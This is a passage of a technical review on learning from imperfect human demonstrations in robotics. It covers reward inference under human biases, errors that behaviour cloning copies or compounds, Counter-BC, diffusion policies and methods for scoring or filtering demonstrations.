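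Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted human actions far better than Boltzmann rationality, and about as well as a cloned policy that needed far more human data. It adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. The researchers supplied the reward, so these results don't show how well the model infers rewards. The model also doesn't explain why someone keeps taking route A. They may do it out of habit or because they like a bakery on the way.

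### What a known bias reveals

A perfectly rational commuter takes the motorway every day whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so an observer can learn from the log which route is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 takes the motorway on 52% of days in the first case and nearly always in the second, so the observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often the commuter makes mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some tasks an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but can identify it exactly from Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

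They found a similar effect with short-sightedness in a driving simulation. The driver had one of four reward functions, which gave speed different weights. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so a learner gained almost no information about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so their behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the reward.

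In small random tasks, Chan and colleagues found that nearly every kind of bias they tried could, at some strength, make demonstrations more informative than rational ones, though extreme settings often made inference worse. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Suppose a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and even assuming the wrong version of short-sightedness beat it. The people were simulated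 and had one bias each, so the results don't show how well the approach would handle a real person's mixture of biases.

### How wrong can the model be?

Developers will never have a perfect model of a person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error as the relative entropy between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

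Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any model of human behaviour, a person could behave as closely to the model as we like, yet the reward inferred from their actions could be badly wrong. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues start with the model and change it for one reward function only. Under that reward, the person is unusually likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but they contain every action in the data. The learner's model doesn't include this bias, so the learner infers a different reward. Real people are unlikely to have a bias tailored to a particular dataset.

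The optimistic theorem requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. If θ* are the true weights and θ̃ the inferred ones, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (relative entropy between person and model).

With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let ℓ(θ) be the model's average log loss on the person's actions. Since θ̃ minimises this loss, the curvature gives

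ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̃) ≥ (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

The loss ℓ(θ*) equals the entropy of the person's behaviour plus the relative entropy. No model can have a loss below the person's entropy, so ℓ(θ*) exceeds the loss of any other model by at most the relative entropy.

In the commuter example, habit raises the motorway's share from 70% of days to 80%, a relative entropy of only 0.026. The curvature over the relevant range is at least 0.16, so the guarantee limits the squared error in the inferred weight to at most 0.32. The inferred weight is 1.39 instead of 0.85, which gives a squared error of 0.29. That is within the limit, but a modest habit has still inflated the inferred weight by more than 60%.

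The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Moving up is therefore evidence for both ranges, and a small error in the model may be enough to lead to the wrong one.

In their experiments, errors in the inferred reward stayed small when errors in the model of the human were small. The experiments included simulations of false beliefs and short-sightedness, and a lunar landing game with recordings from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the model more like these players, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number. With a richer reward function, it would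 have more ways to mistake a bias for a goal.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mismatches do no harm at all. Let f be the model's rule for turning rewards into behaviour, and g the person's real rule. Two rewards count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Provided that f would identify the reward up to equivalence if it were correct, it tolerates a different rule g exactly when

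g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t changes each reward only into an equivalent one. Such changes include multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding bonuses that later penalties cancel, as in the bridge example.

A wrong rationality coefficient passes this test because it only rescales the inferred reward, but the rescaling can still lead to a wrong decision about a toll. Short-sightedness can fail the test. The gym member who goes home acts like a consistent planner for whom exercise isn't worth the effort, and the best policy under that planner's reward differs from the best policy under the member's true reward.

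Assuming that people choose optimally is inadequate here even if they do, because a person who always takes the best of three routes never reveals which is second best. Developers may also be wrong about which options the person considered, as with the taxi passenger who never thought of a bicycle. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that this kind of error can sometimes be catastrophic.

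### Before treating a deviation as noise

A designer can first check whether one deviation makes another more likely on the next trip. If 20 of 100 trips use local streets at random, about four of them should come directly after another local trip. If twelve do, something is persisting from one morning to the next, such as a habit, a false belief or roadworks. Ten trips are too few for this test, but the designer can compare even a short log with calendars, passenger records, road closures and weather. The designer should choose these comparisons in advance and confirm any match on new trips.

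It also helps to find out what the person knew and which options they considered. A commuter who expects jams that rarely happen may change route after seeing the real traffic figures, and one who never thought of a third route may take it when the car suggests it. Short-sightedness shows up when we compare choices the same person makes at different times. If the commuter picks the motorway the evening before but repeatedly switches to a more tempting route in the morning, random slips are a poor explanation.

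If the cause is still unclear, the designer can fit several models that each assume a different one, such as random slips, a persistent habit, a false belief or a missing feature. If all the models lead to the same route, the robot can take it without the designer knowing the cause. If they lead to different routes, smoothing means choosing one explanation without evidence, and the designer should collect more data. Observing the person in a task with a known reward can show how they err, though people may have different biases in different tasks.

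The designer can also show the person the recorded trip and ask whether the car should repeat it. For a school run, this may settle the matter in seconds. For a habit or a temptation, the answer is less reliable, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. The designer should therefore ask more than once, both before and after the moment of temptation.

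## When does copying actions copy the mistakes too?

Behaviour cloning uses no reward function and no theory of why people make mistakes, so whether it copies them depends on the loss function and the kind of policy developers train.

### Conflicting actions in one state

Suppose drivers approach a fallen tree in the middle of a wide track. Half of them steer left, which we can write as −1, and half steer right, or +1. If the policy outputs a single action a, its average squared error is

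½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

This is smallest at a = 0, which steers the car straight into the tree. Squared error is lowest at the mean of the recorded actions, even if nobody chose it. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so with an 80:20 split, minimizing it picks the majority's side, much as linear slack did. With an even split, every action from −1 to 1 has the same absolute error, so minimizing it can still steer the car into the tree. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-answer policies sometimes hit obstacles for this reason in a simulated navigation task with four good routes.

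A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both sides. Let p(a) be the share of demonstrations that take action a in some state, and π(a) the probability that the policy gives it. The usual cloning loss is then, on average,

−Σ p(a) log π(a) = H(p) + Σ p(a) log [p(a)/π(a)].

H(p) is the entropy of the recorded actions, which training cannot change. The second term is zero only when π equals p. With enough data, a flexible policy therefore passes the tree on each side half the time. It also reproduces every mistake at its observed rate, so if the commuter misses the slip road on two mornings in ten, the robot does too.

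For data pooled from several unlabelled people, *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives the result as a mixture:

π(a | s) = Σ P(person i | s) × πᵢ(a | s).

How much each demonstrator influences the robot depends on the state. A hesitant driver who spends twice as long at a junction as everyone else supplies twice as many recorded moments there, and so has twice the influence on how the robot behaves there.

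Exact conflicts may be rarer in robot data than the fallen-tree example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) studied generative policies, which refine random numbers into an action over several steps and can therefore produce different actions in the same state. Across 28 benchmarks, single-answer policies with the same network designs did about as well on most tasks. The study also replaced each generated action with the average of 64 samples, which would work very badly if the samples were a mix of left and right. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on pushing a T-shaped block, and from 80% to 76% on hanging up a tool. This is probably because detailed observations almost never repeat, the paper suggests, so the training data rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same input. The network learns to switch quickly between actions as the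 input changes. The same ability could let it fit a slip by linking the slip to an irrelevant detail of the moment when it happened.

Other apparent conflicts come from reaction time. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The best predictor of a person's action was the observation from about ten steps earlier, not the current one. Two people who act differently in the same state may therefore be responding sensibly to different earlier states.

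### How small errors grow

A person who drifts off course steers back, but a cloned policy may drift further, a problem researchers call compounding error. This happens because the policy can reach a state that nobody demonstrated, where its next action is less reliable.

In a simple worst case, the policy makes a mistake with probability q at each step and never recovers from its first one. Over T steps, it gets about qT²/2 steps wrong on average. With q = 0.1%, that is about 5 steps out of 100 or 19 out of 200. A policy that recovered immediately would average only 0.1 or 0.2 wrong steps.

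The demonstrator's own slips add to the problem. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, divide the learner's error rate into q, the rate at which the demonstrator acts badly, and an extra rate u that comes from imperfect training. The chance of completing t steps without a mistake is

(1 − q − u)^t.

More data can reduce u but not q. If both are 1% per step, the learner completes 100 steps without a mistake 13% of the time. Perfect training (u = 0) would raise this only to 37%.

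When actions are discrete, a cloned policy's errors may compound only mildly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that cloning with the log loss can match a deterministic expert's whole trajectories, with an error bound that does not grow with the length of the task. But the bound only covers how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, so the policy can still copy the demonstrator's habitual errors.

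Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the system naturally damps disturbances. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise one system but not the other, so a learner that copies them risks increasing its errors. The result covers every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, including IRL without further practice.

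One way to avoid this problem is to use demonstrations that vary widely enough around the expert's usual path. Slightly untidy demonstrations can therefore be better training data than tidy ones. For example, a driver who drifts towards the kerb and steers back shows the robot how to recover. If a developer smooths out the drift, the data no longer includes that recovery. In *ExpertGen* (2026), a policy that learned from scripted demonstrations with limited coverage did much worse when something disturbed it partway through a task.

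Developers can also collect examples of recovery deliberately, by disturbing the robot while a person controls it, or by letting the learned policy control the robot and asking an expert what it should have done in the states it reached. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) object in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that most such remedies need an expert on call or repeated use of a simulator, which can be prohibitively expensive for safety-critical systems.

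### Favouring the most common action

Sasaki and Yamashina try to remove slips using only the recorded data. They clone the demonstrations once, then clone them again with each recorded action weighted by the probability that the previous policy gave it:

maximise Σ π_old(a | s) log π(a | s).

For a flexible policy in a single state, the first round gives p(a). Each later round multiplies by p(a) again and rescales, so after k rounds

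π(a) ∝ p(a)^k.

They use five rounds, which turn the commuter's odds of 4 to 1 for the motorway into 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. In the Boltzmann model, this is the same as multiplying the rationality coefficient β by five. The robot acts like a commuter with the same preferences who chooses much more carefully. This behaviour is right only if the two local trips were mistakes.

The method requires the good action to be the most common one. If 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 40% stop, five rounds raise the share of rolling to 88%. Other methods have a similar requirement. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) needs more than half of the data to be of high quality.

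With continuous actions, the height of a peak in the action distribution matters more than the share of actions it contains. Suppose 70% of the actions are good and form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 30% are errors that form one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors' peak is about twice as high, so the policy can settle on them. If the errors are widely scattered, the policy can learn the good actions even when they are a minority. In one of Sasaki and Yamashina's tests, slightly more than half of the recorded actions were deliberately random, yet their method matched the expert on all three simulated robots.

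It did worse when every error was the same, an action of zero. Human demonstrations contain similar errors. *Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports 3,007 moments of inaction in 4,500 human demonstrations, and in Cowling's experiment, an arm trained on recordings that began with a pause learned to stay at rest.

The next table gives results from another test with random errors. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to the expert.

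| Simulated robot | One cloned policy | Average of five cloned policies | Five policies with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Running | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Hopping | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Walking | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Averaging several policies accounts for much of the gain, especially for the walking robot. Reweighting adds most for the running one.

### Actions the person might have meant

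Reweighting can copy or ignore a recorded action, but it cannot correct one. Counterfactual behaviour cloning, or Counter-BC, can. Sagheb and Losey start from the model described earlier, in which the shown action is the intended action plus an error, a = a* + ε. Around each recorded action they draw a set of alternatives,

C(s, a) = all actions a′ with ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ Δ,

on the assumption that the person may have meant any of them. The radius Δ plays the same role for actions as the width of Silver and colleagues' corridor did for paths. The general form of the loss is

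loss = −Σ Σ R(s, a′) log π(a′ | s),

where the first sum covers the recorded pairs, the second covers the alternatives in each set, and R is the weight on each alternative. Ordinary cloning allows only the recorded action and sets R = 1. Sasaki and Yamashina's method also allows only the recorded action, but sets R to the previous policy's probability. ILEED sets it to the person's estimated skill.

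Counter-BC sets R to the current policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. Let Z be the total probability that the policy gives to the set, so that the rescaled probabilities are π̂ = π/Z. For one recorded action, the loss becomes

−Σ π̂ log π = −Σ π̂ log π̂ − log Z.

The first term on the right is the entropy of the policy within the set, which is lowest when the probability there is concentrated on a single element. The second term is zero when all the policy's probability lies inside the set, and grows without limit as that probability moves outside it.

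Suppose the set contains only gentle and firm braking, and the person braked gently. A policy that gives each a probability of 40%, and 20% to actions outside the set, has a loss of 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. Moving all 80% to one kind of braking reduces the loss to 0.22, and raising that to 100% reduces it to zero. The loss is the same whichever kind of braking the policy favors, even though the person only braked gently.

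The policy can choose any action within Δ of the demonstrated one, and its choice depends on the rest of the data. Suppose the driver braked with a force of 0.3 in one state and 0.7 in a nearly identical one. With Δ = 0.1, the two sets of allowed actions do not overlap, so the policy has to change sharply between the states. With Δ = 0.2, both sets contain 0.5, so the policy can use that action in both states. A larger radius Δ therefore permits a simpler policy, but that policy may be further from what people did.

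The loss does not directly reward simplicity. Sagheb and Losey instead rely on the tendency of neural networks to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The loss also does not correct a consistent bias, since a policy that always brakes late can be simple and have zero loss.

### How well Counter-BC works

Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a unit sphere and choosing a radius from 0.2 for skilled teachers to 0.5 for beginners. They used 0.4 in most experiments. Training took about five times as long as ordinary cloning.

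The experiments compared Counter-BC with four other methods on crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart, driving a racing car from images, and placing a can in a bin. The can task used Robomimic, a standard dataset, with 300 demonstrations from six people of varying skill. Demonstrations for the other tasks came from 20 recruited people and from simulated teachers with three kinds of error. The table shows how much better Counter-BC scored than each of the other methods.

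| Rival method | Intersection | Pole | Racing car | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning weighted by estimated skill | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |
| Cloning with a memory of recent states | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| Sasaki and Yamashina's method | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |

The racing figures are probably so large because the other policies made little progress, so even a small improvement is large in relative terms. The gains of 11 to 21% on the can task are a better guide to what a developer might expect. The skill-weighted method was a simplified form of ILEED without labels for who provided each demonstration, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

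Counter-BC did best when the simulated teacher's errors were evenly spread or followed a bell curve. When the teacher usually acted perfectly but occasionally acted at random, Sasaki and Yamashina's method sometimes beat Counter-BC, as we would expect when the most common action is the right one. With no errors, all the methods performed about equally. With the largest errors, they all did little better than chance on the racing car task.

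The same 20 people also taught a real robot arm to play air hockey. Each practised with a joystick for two to five minutes, then gave two minutes of demonstrations that included missed and off-centre shots. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method on 200 to 3,200 recorded moments (10 to 160 seconds of play). They repeated the training and testing 50 times per method.

Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning, skill-weighted cloning and Sasaki and Yamashina's method, and took less time per hit. All these differences were statistically significant. It also moved the arm less per hit than the other methods except skill-weighted cloning, whose arm stayed near its starting point and often missed. These results show that Counter-BC can help when data are very scarce and everyone has the same aim. The experiment did not include a diffusion policy, a type of generative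 policy that many robotics researchers now use.

### Lowering entropy and raising it

Counter-BC favours low-entropy policies, while maximum entropy IRL uses the highest-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrations. The two are compatible because maximum entropy IRL describes behaviour the observer is uncertain about, and Counter-BC is for deciding how the robot should act.

The maximum entropy description of the commuter's ten trips has an entropy of 0.50, while the choices of a robot that uses it to take the better route every day have an entropy of zero. The conflict arises only if the robot samples its route from the description. The developers should still keep the description, because a planner can weigh the inferred preference against a toll, and a policy that always takes the motorway doesn't contain that information.

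### When a confident policy is wrong

Confidence is a poor goal when a task has several good solutions. At the fallen tree, the recorded actions are −1 and +1. If Δ is 1 or more, driving straight ahead lies in both sets, so a policy can confidently drive into the tree and still have zero loss.

With Δ = 0.4 the sets are separate, and Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to settle on one side, which would avoid the tree. But their experiments use a policy shaped like a single bell curve, and if exactly the same state recurs, the best fit can still be in the middle. The −log Z term averages 1.64 for the best curve centred on 0 and 1.99 for the best one centred on +1, and the entropy term is nearly the same for both.

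Sasaki and Yamashina's weights preserve an exact 50:50 split between two routes, but five rounds turn a chance imbalance of 55:45 into 73:27. This is harmless if the routes are equally good, but if they reflect different goals, the group that takes the less common route gradually loses influence. Sagheb and Losey suggest separating demonstrators by intent before applying their method.

Counter-BC also fails when errors are larger than the radius. If a person presses left instead of right, the recorded action is −1 instead of +1, and a radius of 0.4 does not reach the intended action. A radius of 2 would include it, but would also include almost every other action. Sasaki and Yamashina's method handles rare errors of this size better. Another problem is that actions with nearby values may produce quite different behaviour. Sagheb and Losey advise a smaller radius or another measure of distance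 in such cases.

Neither method can recover the good actions when most of the demonstrations contain the same mistake. If most drivers roll through the stop sign, a confident policy will roll through it more reliably than one trained by ordinary cloning.

### Diffusion policies and mixed-quality data

A diffusion policy learns to remove random noise that developers add to recorded actions. To act, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by what the robot observes. Different starting noise can lead to different routes, so the policy doesn't have to average left and right. But it is still trained to match the distribution of the recorded actions, including the mistakes.

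Wei and colleagues measured what a model copies from imperfect demonstrations. In a simulated maze, they had 50 smooth demonstrations and 5,000 jerky ones. In a sorting task, they had 50 demonstrations with blocks in the correct bins and 200 with the bins swapped. They compared training on the good data alone, training on both sets with the best weighting they could find, and their own method.

| Result | Good data only | Both, weighted | Wei and colleagues' method |
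|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: reached the goal | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Maze: jerkiness (lower is better) | 31.9 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Sorting: blocks placed in either bin | 61.9% | 87.2% | 95.0% |
| Sorting: placed blocks in the correct bin | 98.6% | 26.0% | 98.2% |

Policies learned useful skills from the poor data, such as finding a way through the maze and gripping blocks, but those trained on the ordinary mixture also learned to move jerkily and choose the wrong bins. In the sorting task, the correct demonstrations had 90% of the weight in the loss, yet the robot chose the correct bin only about a quarter of the time. If observations rarely repeat, as Pan and colleagues found, giving the correct demonstrations extra weight may help little, because in most states the only nearby examples are wrong.

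Wei and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that a diffusion policy settles the overall plan of an action while noise is high and the fine movements as the noise falls. They therefore used the jerky demonstrations only at high noise, where the noise hides the jerkiness, and the wrongly sorted ones only at low noise, where the policy learns how to grip a block but not where to put it. On a real robot with a large public collection of mixed data, the method built towers up to 33% taller than weighted training did. *X-Diffusion* (2025) applied a similar idea to human demonstrations that a robot could not always physically reproduce. Using each demonstration at suitable noise levels worked better than training on only the feasible ones, which worked better than training on all of them indiscriminately.

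Jia and colleagues instead limit where a generative policy uses randomness. Their program finds moments with similar recent movements and measures how much people's next actions differ. Where those actions differ widely, the policy starts from random noise. Elsewhere, it starts mainly from the robot's recent movements. In real-world tests, this raised average success by 16.67% over a standard generative policy and cut the time to compute an action by 83%. But the measure is high both where people choose between good routes and where they are merely erratic, so the method may preserve variety that developers would rather remove.

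Wei and colleagues' method avoids that confusion only because the developers first specify which data are good. This was easy in their experiments because they had created the poor data themselves or had collected the good data for the task. In a pooled archive of human demonstrations, someone has to separate the good data from the poor.

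## Which demonstrations should be removed before training?

Developers can also delete bad demonstrations before training. Silver and colleagues' filter removed single moments that contradicted the rest of a drive, while the altered imitation losses keep every recording but make the learner copy it less literally. Much recent work in robotics instead scores each complete demonstration for quality and trains only on the best.

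### One skilled operator or six mixed ones

Most of this work uses the Robomimic data, which *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* introduced in 2021. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. Six other operators recorded 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

The smaller set from one person was at least as good for cloning as the mixed set on every task that had both. Policies with a memory of recent states lifted a cube and moved a can every time when trained on either set. On Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer, the policies succeeded 71% of the time when trained on the single operator's data and 65% when trained on the mixed data. The table gives the results for Square, in which the robot places a square nut on a rod.

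| Training data for Square | Policy without memory | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 59% | 66% |
| 200 from experienced and inexperienced operators | 47% | 73% |
| All 300 from the six operators | 53% | 78% |
| 200 from the single operator | 79% | 84% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of the experienced pair made the policy without memory 12 percentage points worse and the policy with memory 7 points better. Whether a demonstration does harm therefore depends on the policy trained on it.

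Later studies of the same data differ on how much deletion helps. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trained diffusion policies and found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square. Performance on Transport improved with less than a third of the data, and about 15% was enough for lifting the cube. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, trained 267 policies and compared each selection with a random one of the same size. On Square, the full set gave 79.7% success, a random half 70.7% and the shortest half 76.5%. The choice of half mattered, but no selection was significantly better than the full set. The results don't rule out gains of up to about 6 points.

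Xu and colleagues also show that a test can easily give misleading results. In their first evaluation, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then changed which saved version of each policy they reported, how many attempts it made and the random seed for the tests. With the same training seeds, the same selection lowered success from 80.5% to 79.5%.

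### Scoring how smoothly the arm moves

Skilled people usually move smoothly, and a program can measure smoothness without training a policy. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, propose two such scores under the name RINSE. The first, spectral arc length, comes from rehabilitation medicine. It splits the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and calculates

SAL = −Σ √[(fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²],

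where Lₖ is the logarithm of the amplitude at frequency fₖ. The sum is the length of the curve that plots one against the other. Hesitations and small corrections make the curve jagged and therefore longer.

The second score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece and averages the distance between the pieces and their curves. The cuts keep the score from penalising the abrupt movements a grasp requires.

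Kulkarni and colleagues report that success on Transport rose by 16 percentage points, from 39% with all 300 demonstrations to 55% with the 50 best by spectral arc length. On Square, subsets selected by the paper's two scores gave 72% and 75% success, compared with 76% for the full set. When a real arm pushed a block, with 25 attempts per policy, success was 88% with the best half of the demonstrations by TED, 68% with the full set and an average of 59% with random halves.

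Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, score demonstrations by the total spectral power of the hand's position, reasoning that oscillations and abrupt corrections add power at high frequencies. Five residents of a retirement facility, most around 80 years old, steered a robot arm to open a microwave. Fine-tuning a general-purpose policy on the best-scoring 60% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%.

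However, Xu and colleagues prove that this score does not measure smoothness. By a standard identity (Parseval's), the power summed over all frequencies is

W = Σ |X(k)|² = T × Σ ‖x(t)‖²,

where X is the Fourier transform of the position x, and T is the number of recorded steps. Shuffling the steps into a random order leaves W unchanged. Performing the same movement at half speed doubles both T and the sum, so W quadruples. On Square, ranking by W gave almost the same order as ranking by duration, with a correlation of 0.999. The improvement on the microwave may still be real, but the study did not test whether keeping the shortest 60% would have done as well.

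Spectral arc length has a similar problem. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) measures detection as the chance that a score ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the can task, spectral arc length scored 0.952 at separating experienced from inexperienced operators, but duration alone scored 0.957. Among 40 demonstrations of similar duration, spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) reached 0.896. Only seven of the 40 came from inexperienced operators, but the same pattern appeared on Square.

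Smooth movement also doesn't guarantee success. Bassi scored 3,900 machine-generated attempts of identical length, most of them failures. Spectral arc length was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the successful ones, and TED was clearly worse, at 0.376, because failed attempts often hovered gently while successful ones moved decisively. Policies trained on TED's selection succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for policies trained on a random selection. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed developers would remove failures first, and this result shows how much their method depends on that step.

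### Estimating a demonstration's influence

Motion scores rest on a guess about what good demonstrations look like. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, instead estimate how much each recorded action helps the policy to predict a few validation demonstrations of the desired behaviour. An influence function approximates how the validation loss would change if one training example counted slightly more:

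influence = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(s, a).

The gradients ∇ show how each loss changes with the policy's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative influence means that the example reduces validation loss. Since H is impractically large for modern networks, Lee and colleagues leave it out. They scale each gradient of log π(a | s) to length 1, call the result g(s, a), and reverse the sign so that higher is better:

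score(s, a) = max over validation pairs (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a).

The usual influence function would average over the validation pairs, which can hide useful examples. A validation demonstration contains many different movements, and a good example of gripping is little help in learning to carry an object. Suppose an example has a product of 0.9 with the one validation pair that resembles it and −0.1 with nine others. The mean is 0, so the example looks useless, but the maximum is 0.9. In a test with a real robot, the maximum picked out good demonstrations more accurately and led to better policies.

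The program then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps or removes the demonstration as a whole. When Lee and colleagues selected individual moments instead, they got too many grasps and too few of the movements that lead up to them.

The reported gains are up to 23.2 percentage points in simulation and 30.0 on real robots, compared with the best rival selection method rather than with training on all the data. In simulation, the data held 100 successful demonstrations and 100 in which the operator threw the can outside the bin. The method reached 99.2% success, against 76.0% for the rival. On the real robot, 40 of 100 attempts to grasp a banana had failed, and the method reached 86.7% success, against 56.7% for the rival. The method was also given the true number of successes as the number of demonstrations to keep. These tests therefore mainly show that it can find failures,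 which developers could remove more easily if they had recorded the outcome of each attempt.

Another test used 80 successful demonstrations, all with objects other than a banana. The method chose the half most useful for handling a banana, and the resulting policy succeeded 93.3% of the time.

Developers still have to decide how many demonstrations to delete. *RoboDrop* (2026), which also compares gradients, checks whether its scores fit one group or two better. If two fit better, it removes each demonstration that has a more than 80% probability of belonging to the lower-scoring group. In the paper's real-robot experiments, filtering raised the average success rate from 35.00% to 63.75%.

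A score based on validation loss, like held-out testing, can't detect errors that the training and validation drivers share. If both groups brake half a second late, demonstrations of late braking will be scored as helpful.

### Letting the robot try first

Running the robot avoids that problem because its own failures provide the evidence. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on all the data and runs it at several stages of training. A small classifier then learns from these runs to predict, from the robot's state, whether an attempt will succeed. The method applies the classifier to every state in each human demonstration and deletes the demonstrations whose average score is low.

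On a version of Square that mixed human demonstrations with two scripted strategies, average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four real tasks, it rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The method identified strategies that work for a person but not for the robot, removing demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above, for example, and keeping those that approached from the side.

The classifier compares successful attempts with failed ones, so the robot has to produce both. Agia and colleagues avoid this requirement by estimating each demonstration's influence, meaning how much it made the robot more likely to take the actions in an attempt. They multiply this estimate by +1 if the attempt succeeded or −1 if it failed, and average over attempts. A demonstration that contributed to failures gets a low score even if the robot never succeeds.

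These estimates can be unstable. Xu and colleagues ran their own version of this method three times on Square, which took about 36 GPU hours in total. The correlations between the three rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31.

### An audit with planted defects

Researchers who use natural data can't be sure which demonstrations are bad. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) therefore started with good demonstrations and damaged 40% of them. In the originals, a scripted controller picked up an object in a simple simulator and carried it to a goal. In one version of the damaged data, the defects were subtle: shaky actions, a tremor, an early cut-off or a detour. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while the arm was still carrying it.

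Bedi ranked the demonstrations using seven scores computed without the labels. Bedi then trained policies on 150 demonstrations from each selection, so that the amount of data would not affect the result.

| Score | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, early release | Success after filtering, subtle defects | Success after filtering, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uses actions only* | | | | |
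| Unusual action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71% | 35% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70% | 27% |
| Variability of actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41% | 31% |
| Duration | 0.63 | 0.50 | 57% | 39% |
| Combined action score | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56% | 32% |
| *Also uses states* | | | | |
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 48% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | – | 37% |
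| *For comparison* | | | | |
| No filtering | – | – | 55% | 36% |
| Perfect filtering | – | – | 72% | 63% |

Early release did more damage than the subtle defects, and scores based only on actions did not detect it. Every good demonstration also includes opening the gripper. Opening it is wrong here only because the arm has not reached the goal, and a summary of the actions omits the arm's position. Ranking by smoothness even put the defective demonstrations above the good ones.

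In cloning, shaking largely averages out, while an early release is a systematic error that the policy learns.

The two scores that used states both detected early release fairly well, but one recovered 12 of the 27 points the policy had lost and the other almost none. Bedi tentatively suggests that the weaker score did worse because it compared each demonstration with the average of the whole dataset. The clean majority pulled that average towards clean paths, and Bedi thinks this diluted the signal more than comparing each demonstration only with the most similar ones.

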